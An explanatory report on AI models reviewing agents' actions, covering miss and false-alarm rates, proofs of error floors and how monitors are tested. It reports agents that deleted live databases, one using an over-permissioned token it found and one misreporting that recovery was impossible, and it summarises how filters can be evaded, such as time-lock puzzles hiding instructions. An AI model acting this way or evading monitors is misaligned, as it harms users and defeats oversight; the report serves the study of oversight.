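# Using AI as a monitor or reviewer when some error rate cannot be removed

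## What an AI reviewer does and how it can be wrong

AI oversight is the checking of what AI systems do. AI models now do much of this checking, mainly because there is so much to check. An agent (an AI model that works on a computer by itself, running commands, editing files and calling other services) can take hundreds of actions in a session. Few people will read hundreds of commands with care, so a second model reads them. Models also grade written answers and read medical scans alongside doctors. In all these jobs, the model that does the checking is the *reviewer*, and a person who does it is a *human reviewer*. A reviewer takes in a case, which may be an action, a log or an image, and decides, sometimes wrongly, whether to flag it or let it through.

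The most direct form of AI review is approving an action before it runs. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that does this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes, here "allow" and "block") stands in for the human approver. When the agent proposes a command, the classifier reads it alongside the user's request, and the command doesn't run if the classifier answers "block".

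Other reviewers read the transcript, a log of what an agent read, wrote and did, after the action is over. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with agents that work inside the companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a process in which the agent acts, the reviewer flags suspicious transcripts, and people look at those and decide what to do.

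*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial in which software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them spot cancers. Because at least one radiologist looked at every image, a mistake by the software did not necessarily lead to a mistake by the clinic.

### Blocking and reporting

The difference between the first two jobs matters because an alarm prevents harm only if someone, or something, can act on it in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates "control", which acts before or during an event to prevent failures, from "oversight", which mostly comes afterwards and works through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. The paper adds that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to back it up. This report uses "oversight"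 more broadly, to cover both.

A reviewer may have only seconds to stop a harmful action. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent found an access token with far too many permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups on the same volume. The deletion took seconds, and Farrant (2026) reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

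Two equally skilled reviewers could watch that agent at different times. The first can block commands, so when it flags the deletion, the command never runs and the agent has to look for another way. The second reads the transcript an hour later and flags the same command, but by then the database has been gone for an hour. Any test of accuracy would score the two reviewers equally, because both flagged the command correctly.

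The later report is still useful, because someone can revoke the token, start the recovery and stop the agent from doing it again. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider changed its interface so that deletions take effect only after a delay. Plenty of harm is also slow. If an agent plants a fault in code that nobody will release until next month, a report tomorrow morning is about as good as a block. A report's value depends on how the lag between the action and the alarm compares with the time the damage takes to become permanent. This is presumably why GovAI wants companies to publish the lag between an attack and its detection, which they could easily leave out if they considered only accuracy.

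A reviewer that blocks actions has to judge each one before anyone can see its effects, and it has to decide quickly because the agent is waiting. Its mistakes also stop legitimate work. In auto mode a wrong block does little harm, because the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another path, which adds about one retry. A false alarm from a transcript reader doesn't affect the agent, but a human reviewer has to spend time reading the transcript.

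### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

A *harmful case* is one that the reviewer should flag. A standard from outside the reviewer must determine which cases those are, and that standard often depends on context. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent deletes branches on the remote server. The same command would have been harmless if the user had named those branches.

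Given such a standard, every review ends in one of four ways. The reviewer flags a harmful case, which is a catch, or lets it through, which is a miss. It flags a harmless case, which is a false alarm, or lets it through, as it should. Five rates follow from these:

- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer lets through. Statisticians know it as the false-negative rate.
- The *false alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags.
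- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real.
- The *monitored share* is the fraction of all activity that the reviewer sees at all.

Other fields have their own words for the same things. Doctors speak of sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Machine learning researchers call sensitivity "recall". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST and based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, concluded that common terminology for monitoring AI systems was still at an early stage.

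The miss rate is measured only on harmful cases and the false alarm rate only on harmless ones, so neither has to change if harmful cases become rarer. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on prevalence because it combines the two groups. If a reviewer is moved to a setting where harmful cases are rarer, its alarms can go from mostly right to mostly wrong even though its skill is the same.

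The two kinds of error also do different kinds of harm, and may harm different people. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* points out that in breast screening, a false alarm burdens a healthy woman and uses staff time and money, while a miss can delay diagnosis until the cancer becomes apparent between screenings or is found at a later stage in the next round. A single number can measure how good a reviewer is only after someone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss.

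Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. Somebody follows up a false alarm and finds nothing, but a miss looks the same as the harmless cases that the reviewer rightly let through. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it built a reviewer to detect cheating by models during its evaluations. It revised the reviewer several times to cut false alarms and estimated the miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but it still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. An operator who sees few alarms can't tell from that alone whether the agents are behaving well or the reviewer is missing a great deal.

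The monitored share is easy to forget because it isn't a property of the reviewer. Auto mode, for instance, lets an agent read files and edit those inside its own project without calling the classifier. This is sensible because reading changes nothing and version control (software that keeps earlier copies of files) makes the edits easy to review. But a reviewer can't catch problems in actions that are never sent to it, and a miss rate measured only on the cases it reviewed leaves those problems out. GovAI argues that companies should publish the monitored share too, separately for each type of deployment.

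### A running example

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. One reviewer checks every action before it runs. It misses 10% of the harmful ones and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. An ordinary day then looks like this:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
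| Total | about 4,090 | about 995,910 | 1,000,000 |

So the reviewer misses 10 dangerous actions and raises about 4,000 false alarms a day. The company is imaginary, but the error rates are based on measurements. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The 10% miss rate is a round number within the range of roughly 6% to 17% measured for the same system on two sets of dangerous actions. The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real figure for any given company could be very different. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites the Swedish trial, where screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, so prevalence there was at least 64 times as high as in the example.

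The table gives a precision of 90 out of 4,090, or about 2%, so roughly one alarm in 45 is real. Overall accuracy, the share of all actions that the reviewer judges correctly, is 99.6%. A "reviewer" that let everything through without looking would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would be right about all 999,900 harmless actions. When harmful cases are this rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure, because it can rank a reviewer that does nothing above one that stops 90 harmful actions a day.

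The table also assumes that the reviewer sees every action. If it saw only 90% of them, and the harmful ones were spread evenly, 10 harmful actions a day would bypass it and it would miss 9 of the 90 it saw. A total of 19 would get through, compared with 10 under full coverage. If the reviewer sees a share *m* of actions and misses a share *r* of the harmful ones it sees, the share of harmful actions that get through is 1 − *m*(1 − *r*). The even spread is an optimistic assumption if anyone is trying to get harmful actions past the reviewer, because they will look for the part it doesn't see.

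### When one miss is too many

Whether ten misses a day is a lot depends on how much harm each one can do. If the worst outcome is an overwritten scratch file, ten a day is a nuisance. A role is *high-stakes* when a single miss can cause an irreparable loss.

How harmful an action looks doesn't reliably show whether it can be repaired. Two other deletions described in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* resemble the one at PocketOS. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told its user that the platform could not restore it. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removed the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later only because Amazon's support staff found another snapshot internally. In all three cases the agent's instructions failed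 to stop it, and the data survived in a layer of the system that the agent couldn't reach. Without that layer, a reviewer who let the same command through would have allowed a permanent loss. Whether a role is high-stakes therefore depends partly on how the company has arranged its backups and permissions. Repair can also be incomplete. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers could not recover the 30 hours they had lost.

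Some harms have no such layer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10 on which deleting rows from a live database is a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The rows can be restored from a backup, but a leak can't be undone once strangers have copies.

A reviewer with a good average can still miss errors that cause permanent losses. Suppose that in the running example only one miss in 1,000 causes a loss beyond repair. The company can fix the other 999, so its record looks very good. But ten misses a day is 3,650 a year, which means between three and four permanent losses a year on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one such loss within a year is 97%. Halving the miss rate to 5% lowers that chance only to 84%, and even a miss rate of 1% leaves it at 31%. Some companies could accept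 that risk, but others, such as a hospital or a power grid operator, plainly could not. The reviewer's average is the same for both, so a company can't tell from the average alone whether the risk is acceptable.

The number of permanent losses a day is the product of four quantities: the number of actions, the share that are harmful, the share of harmful actions that get through, and the share of those that nobody can repair. In the example this is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01, or one permanent loss every hundred days. A better reviewer changes only the third number. If training cannot bring that number, 10% in the example, to zero, other parts of the system have to change. The company could give its agents fewer permissions, put another checker behind the first, send some cases to people, or keep backups where no agent can touch them. Each of these would reduce permanent losses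 even if the reviewer stayed the same.

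## Whether every trained model keeps some error rate

Researchers have published several proofs that a trained model must always make some mistakes, but the proofs rest on different premises, and most of them concern something other than reviewing. They therefore don't settle whether the 10% miss rate in the running example could ever reach zero. They share the idea of an *error floor*, which is the error rate that remains however much anyone improves or enlarges a given kind of model, or a panel of models, under stated conditions. Some floors hold only for models that never decline to answer, and others only for reviewers that run faster than the system they watch. A company that can change the condition may be able to get below the floor.

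### When the input doesn't settle the answer

The oldest argument applies to any reviewer, human or AI. A reviewer's verdict can depend only on what the reviewer sees and perhaps on chance. If two cases look identical to the reviewer but only one is harmful, it has no basis for treating them differently, so over many such pairs it will get some wrong.

Suppose that in 200 of the company's million daily actions, the agent that cleans up old branches deletes remote branches after a vague request to tidy up. The user wanted the deletion in 190 cases and didn't in the other 10, and nothing in the request or the command distinguishes the two groups. Those 10 are among the day's 100 harmful actions. A reviewer that lets all 200 through makes 10 mistakes, all misses. If it flags all 200, it makes 190, all false alarms. If it flags a random share *q*, it makes 10(1 − *q*) + 190*q* = 10 + 180*q* mistakes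 on average, which is never below 10.

The *Bayes error* is the lowest overall error rate that any classifier could reach on given inputs. If η(*x*) is the share of cases with input *x* that are harmful, the best classifier gives the more common answer for each *x* and is wrong on the smaller share. The Bayes error is therefore the average of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)) over all cases. For the 200 deletions, this is min(0.05, 0.95) = 0.05. If every other action were clear-cut, the Bayes error of the whole job would be 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, but a reviewer that reached this minimum would still miss 10% of the harmful actions.

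Bayes error limits the total of misses and false alarms, not misses alone, so the 10% miss rate could still come down. The company could remove all 10 misses by flagging all 200 deletions, but that would add 190 false alarms to the 4,000 it already has. Any reviewer reaches a miss rate of zero if it flags everything, so a minimum miss rate is meaningful only for a stated false alarm rate.

The Bayes error also depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose it could also read the user's earlier messages, and these split the 200 deletions into a group of 188 with 2 harmful ones and a group of 12 with 8 harmful ones. The best policy is then to allow the 188 and flag the 12, which gives 2 misses and 4 false alarms, or 6 mistakes instead of 10. More training on the command alone could not have achieved this. If the system asked the user which branches to delete, there might be no mistakes left.

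Disagreement about the right label has the same effect. Suppose 70% of competent human reviewers would call a transcript harmless and 30% would call it harmful. If the official label comes from whichever reviewer is on duty, even the best possible AI reviewer will disagree with it 30% of the time. If the company instead used the majority vote of many people, most of that 30% would disappear without any change to the model. Some of a reviewer's measured error therefore comes from inconsistent labels.

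This argument is sound, and its premises hold in nearly every real review job because reviewers rarely see everything relevant to a case. But it doesn't establish how large the minimum error rate is. Finding that requires estimating how often cases that look alike have different right answers, and the argument is consistent with a rate as low as one in a billion.

### Facts that appear once

Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can infer from examples, gives a numerical lower bound on the rate of *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model (a model trained to produce text) presents as fact. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked how often such a model must hallucinate even if every document in its training data is true.

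They considered arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. They assumed that the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that it produces pieces of information as often as they occur in natural text. They also assumed that no statement missing from the training data stands out as more likely to be true than the others.

Any training set, however large, is missing some true facts, and these will appear in new text at some rate. Statisticians can estimate that rate from the share of the training data that consists of facts appearing exactly once, because a sample with many such facts has probably missed many others. A calibrated model has to put about that much of its probability on statements it has never seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability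 goes to false statements. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about the share of once-seen facts, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections that are small when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of what a calibrated model generates about lunches should be false.

Kalai and Vempala added that this doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear many times in its training data, on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, or on claims that someone could check against a source text supplied with the question. Most of a reviewer's work is of the last kind, because its input includes the command or transcript. Their bound matters to a reviewer mainly when the verdict depends on a one-off fact that the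 input leaves out, such as whether a particular access token belongs to this project. The obvious remedy is to include that fact in the input.

### From judging to generating

A later theorem comes closer to a reviewer's job because it connects generating text with judging it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set up a test they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem, in its form without prompts, is

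err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the rate at which it fails the Is-It-Valid test, |*V*| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

In the proof, the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the errors and wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of natural text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates these errors at a rate of at least *a*. A calibrated model must also place about *b* of its probability on texts that the judge rejects. The valid texts among them each have a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest falls on errors. The model's total error rate is therefore at least *a* + *b*, minus the two corrections. Because the test is half valid texts and half errors, *a* + *b*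 is exactly twice the judge's error rate.

When there is no pattern to learn, the judge does badly, so the generator must do badly too. The earlier result is a special case of this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

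This theorem implies that a model that is bad at judging validity will also be bad at generating valid outputs. Rearranged, the inequality gives err_iiv ≤ ½(err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ), which is an upper bound on judging errors. If |*V*|/|*E*| and δ are small, a well-calibrated model that generates errors 4% of the time would misjudge at most about 2% of the test items. To get a lower bound, someone must show separately that validity can't be learned from the data. The test also differs from a reviewer's work because its bad items are random errors, while an agent's harmful actions are not a random sample.

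The formula gives no useful lower bound for a reviewer that answers only "allow" or "block", with one right answer per case, because |*V*|/|*E*| is then 1 and the right-hand side can't rise above zero. The 2025 paper covers this case with another theorem, which for two options reduces to err ≥ opt, where opt is the error rate of the best classifier in the model's family. This is close to a truism, since no reviewer can beat the best in its family, but it shows that an error floor can belong to one family of models and disappear with a better one. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The pronoun is not among the two words it uses, so it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses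 the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

Kalai and colleagues list five causes of error: facts that follow no pattern, models poorly suited to the task, problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, use on cases unlike those in training, and mistakes in the training data. One of their examples of a poorly suited model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and reliably gave the right answer, one. All five causes can affect a reviewer. But a better model, fresher training cases or cleaner labels would reduce three of them, and missing facts can often be supplied in the input. Only computational hardness looks like a permanent limit, and it affects only reviewers that have to solve such problems.

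#### The escape by abstaining

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that never hallucinates, because "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system isn't calibrated, so the bound doesn't apply to it. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had the initial training on text but none of the later training that shapes their behavior. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states both that hallucinations are not inevitable and that accuracy will never reach 100%. These claims are consistent because a model that abstains on an unanswerable question makes no false statement but doesn't answer correctly either.

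Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the same setting and traced hallucination to a simpler cause they call innovation, which means giving some probability to statements outside the training data. Any model that does this will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and more training data alone doesn't prevent it. Their proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and it treats a statement as true only if it could occur in the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia that stated a correct fact absent from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating. These assumptions are reasonable for recalling trivia but fit a reviewer badly, because a reviewer has evidence about the new case that makes some verdicts much more likely than others.

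When a reviewer abstains, it passes the case to someone else. This keeps the reviewer from making an error, but the system still makes one if the person who receives the case gets it wrong.

### Errors on infinitely many inputs

The broadest claim comes from computability theory, which studies what any program could compute given unlimited time. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that always produces an output, and the truth as a function *f* that gives one correct answer for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its answer differs from *f* on at least one input.

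Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all the possible inputs in a row, and then choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first input, the second model on the second, and so on. With reviewers in place of language models, the start of the table might look like this:

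| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | **flag** | allow | flag |
| Reviewer 2 | flag | **flag** | allow |
| Reviewer 3 | allow | flag | **allow** |
| Correct answer | allow | allow | flag |

Every reviewer on the list is wrong at least once, and the list can include every training stage of every model that runs within a given time limit. A variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many inputs. (With only two possible verdicts, the way to do it is to come back to each reviewer infinitely often and contradict it every time.)

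The proof uses diagonalization, which means it starts with the reviewers and defines the correct answers so that each reviewer gets at least one wrong. This shows that no reviewer is right under *every* conceivable standard of harm, but not that every reviewer fails under the standard a particular company uses. Nobody has shown that a standard such as "would delete data the user wanted to keep" behaves like a function built by diagonalization.

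Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as programmed safeguards, knowledge bases and human control. They call this a direct corollary of their result. The advice may well be good, but the theorem gives it little support. A model combined with a programmed safeguard is still a program, so diagonalization could produce a truth that the combination also gets wrong. The aids add information about the *actual* standard, which would help even if the theorem were false. Xu and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply to a model that refuses to answer, and that their work gives little insight into probabilities.

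#### How probable the errors are

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a reply by Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), accepts that every model errs on infinitely many inputs and proves a slightly stronger version of that claim. But it argues that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny total probability. Suppose that the first possible input comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A reviewer that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the others is wrong on infinitely many, but its error rate is only (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. For the company in the running example, that would be roughly one mistake a day.

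The main theorem is that a training method exists that can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and however the inputs are distributed. The theorem assumes that there is enough training data, that it comes from the same distribution as later cases, and that its answers are always acceptable. The proof uses a very simple method, which memorizes the answers to the inputs in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every input short enough to come up often.

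The paper acknowledges that the amount of data needed can be huge, and that this is unavoidable under assumptions this weak. There are about 200 trillion ten-character strings from a 27-character alphabet, and the transcripts a reviewer reads are thousands of characters long. Suzuki and colleagues don't offer memorization as a practical method. Their theorem is meant to show that if a model hallucinates often enough to matter, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

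They seem right on that question, so the work of Xu and colleagues can't explain a miss rate of 10%, or of 1%. But their own theorem gives a company less assurance than its title suggests. It assumes that every input has an acceptable answer, so Bayes error can't arise. It also assumes that future cases resemble the training cases. Someone who wants to get a harmful action past the reviewer can undermine that second assumption by deliberately looking for inputs on which the reviewer fails, so inputs that were rare in training can become common.

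#### A floor at any height

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) addresses the cases between "finitely many errors" and "infinitely many errors of negligible probability". It studies a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and reveals the language's strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a new string that belongs to the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown in 2024 that if the collection is countable (its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

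Panigrahi and colleagues proved a different result for uncountable collections: for every error rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection on which some algorithm achieves that rate in the long run and no algorithm does better. So an exact error floor of 3%, or 30%, is mathematically possible. For one collection, the opponent can even keep any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

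These floors appear only in uncountable collections, where most of the languages have no finite description. Any standard of harm that a company could write down, as a policy or a program, belongs to a countable collection, where the long-run floor is zero. That result is less reassuring for a reviewer than for an algorithm that generates strings, because the algorithm can avoid strings it is unsure of, while a reviewer has to judge every case that arrives. Reviewing is closer to identifying the language, for which the classical results are much more pessimistic.

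Abstaining can prevent errors here as well, but it leaves some answerable questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that may answer yes, no or "abstain". A program that always abstains is never wrong, so the question is how much it can answer without error. In any formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a program that always stops and never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some statements that the theory does prove or refute. Similarly, a reviewer that had to decide, for every possible script, whether it would ever delete a certain file could avoid all errors only by leaving some scripts undecided. If it blocked those, it would stop some harmless ones. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result with no bearing on how often deployed systems err, and it doesn't apply to simpler theories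 such as arithmetic with addition alone.

### Reviewers with less computing power than the model they watch

Cryptography gives a high minimum error rate when a reviewer faces a deliberate attacker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters, which are reviewers that read a model's prompts or outputs. The filter can't see inside the model, but its designers may query the model while they train the filter.

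Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that can be made to produce harmful outputs by adversarial prompts that no significantly faster filter can tell from the innocent ones. Generating these adversarial prompts takes about as long as generating the innocent ones. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. The best-known construction relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides it in ordinary-looking text, so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

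If a filter can't tell two kinds of prompt apart, it must flag both at nearly the same rate. A filter with the running example's 0.4% false alarm rate would flag about 0.4% of the adversarial prompts, so it would miss about 99.6% of them. It could lower that miss rate only by raising its false alarm rate by about the same amount.

Giving a filter more time to run doesn't always help. Two variants of the theorem cover any filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual mathematical stand-in for "practical"), but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key. A separate theorem covers filters on outputs. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the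 model did.

All of these results show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorems also leave two openings for oversight. The main theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, though such a filter would be expensive to run. And the attacker's puzzle hides the instruction, but an agent that solves the puzzle and acts on it still has to send a command, which a reviewer of actions can read. The theorem on output filters applies only when the harm in an output is hard to recognize; Ball and colleagues note that the filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognize. An order to delete a live database is usually easy to recognize as harmful, but a subtle fault planted in a large code change may not be.

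### Random and systematic error

How easily a company can reduce a measured error rate depends on what kinds of mistakes it includes, and none of these theorems covers that. If a mistake is *random*, the same model may well get the case right when asked again, whereas it makes a *systematic* mistake every time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from variance by putting each question to the same model at least 30 times. *Bias* is how far the average answer is from the truth, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around that average. In the standard statistical decomposition the paper used, expected error is the sum of squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. The paper assumed the noise to be zero because its tasks had well-defined answers.

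If a reviewer's flag is scored as 1 and a pass as 0, the correct score for a harmful case is 1. When the reviewer flags such a case 90% of the time, the squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. They add up to the miss rate of 0.10, and nine-tenths of it is variance. If the reviewer never flags the case, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0.

Two reviewers might each miss 10 of the company's 100 harmful actions a day in different ways. The first has a 10% chance of missing each action, while the second always misses 10 particular actions and always catches the other 90. A test that shows each case once can't distinguish them. But suppose the company asks three times about each action and takes the majority answer. If the three answers are independent, the first reviewer misses an action only when at least two are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³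 = 2.8% of the time. Its misses fall from 10 a day to about 3, while the second reviewer still misses 10. Taking the majority can also make errors slightly more common: if a reviewer misses a case 60% of the time, the majority of three answers misses it about 65% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. They say averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Averaging is more practical for a reviewer, because reading a command three times before it runs only adds cost and delay.

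The random share of a reviewer's error has to be measured. Hägele and colleagues found that, across the 2025 models they tested, the random share of error rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, not the review of other agents' work, so it isn't safe to assume the same proportions for a reviewer.

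Repeating a question can also serve as a test of whether to trust the answer. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two versions were inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The method works well for birthdays, because two independent wrong guesses will seldom name the same date. It works less well for "allow" or "block" verdicts, because a reviewer choosing between them at random would agree with itself half the time. Repetition also doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently.

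A systematic error in one model isn't necessarily unavoidable for all models. Retraining may remove it, and so may switching to a different model, unless that model makes the same error. But if the input itself is misleading, the mistake will look like bias in every model that sees only that input. A company therefore can't tell from repeated answers alone whether it has found a weakness of its reviewer or the Bayes error of the task.

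### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who call a reviewer's error rate irreducible may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

People who say that every trained model keeps some error rate may mean that the lowest achievable rate is above zero. This is almost certainly true for most review jobs, and it is enough to point out that the reviewer lacks some of the information it needs to judge every case correctly. The more elaborate theorems add special cases: models that guess at facts they could not have learned, standards of harm constructed to make a given program fail, and filters that don't have time to solve a puzzle. But knowing that the minimum is above zero doesn't tell us how high it is. The minimum also usually applies to misses and false alarms combined, so it doesn't by itself prevent a company from having very few misses if it accepts enough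 false alarms.

They may mean that the minimum error rate is large. That claim needs evidence about the particular job, such as how often actions that look the same to the reviewer turn out differently, or how often well-informed human reviewers disagree about them. The theorems that give large error rates apply under narrow conditions. The 20% for birthdays applies to a base model recalling facts from memory, and the near-total failure in the work of Ball and colleagues applies to a filter facing a specially built model. Neither result is an estimate for a reviewer that reads an agent's commands alongside the user's request.

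People who say an error rate cannot be removed may also mean only that nobody has yet shown a lower one. The 6% to 17% error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode are an example. A better classifier, or the same one with more context, might soon do better, and none of the proofs rules that out.

A company deciding whether to switch on a reviewer today needs to know the reviewer's measured error rate, and the theorems will hardly affect its decision. They matter more to a company that is counting on a future reviewer with no misses. With 100 harmful actions a day, even a miss rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the running example, would let through about 37 a year.

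## Measuring how often the reviewer is wrong

To measure a reviewer's error rates, a company gives it cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. Collecting enough realistic harmful cases is much harder than counting the mistakes, and so is finding out what happens to an alarm after the reviewer raises it.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

The company first has to write down what the reviewer should flag. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved. People labeling cases need different evidence for each. They may recognize a mistaken deletion from the command alone, but they have to know what the user allowed before they can recognize an unauthorized one. To notice a strategy, they may have to read the whole session.

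The labelers should usually see more than the reviewer does. If they see only the same command and request, a harmful case that looks harmless to the reviewer will look harmless to them too, and the test will count the reviewer's miss as a correct answer.

The definition also needs a rule for disagreements, such as having two people label each case and a third settle disputes. If two careful labelers disagree about 5% of the harmful cases, a measured miss rate of 1% means very little.

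### Building the test sets

The test needs a set of harmless cases and a set of harmful ones. A company can take the harmless cases from ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its 10,000 real actions. If harmful actions were as rare as in the running example, a sample of that size would contain about one, which is too few to distort the result.

Harmful cases are much harder to get. The company in the example would have to label about a million randomly sampled actions to find 100 of them. Developers therefore use *synthetic attacks*, transcripts constructed to show an agent doing something harmful. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic assess their monitoring this way. Real incidents also make good test cases, but they are rare and over-represent the kinds of harm that people notice.

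The choice of harmful test cases largely determines the measured miss rate. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of crude attacks and 82% of subtle ones. On a test set with 90 crude attacks and 10 subtle ones, it would miss 10% overall. With 50 of each, the same reviewer would miss 42%. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (AISI, 2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% with harder test cases.

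Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Test results predict failures in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use, and software engineers had no method for converting results from one environment to another. A company with an AI reviewer faces a harder version of this problem, because it doesn't know what mix of harmful actions its agents will produce. It can at least report the miss rate separately for each kind of harm, so that good results on easy cases don't hide bad results on hard ones.

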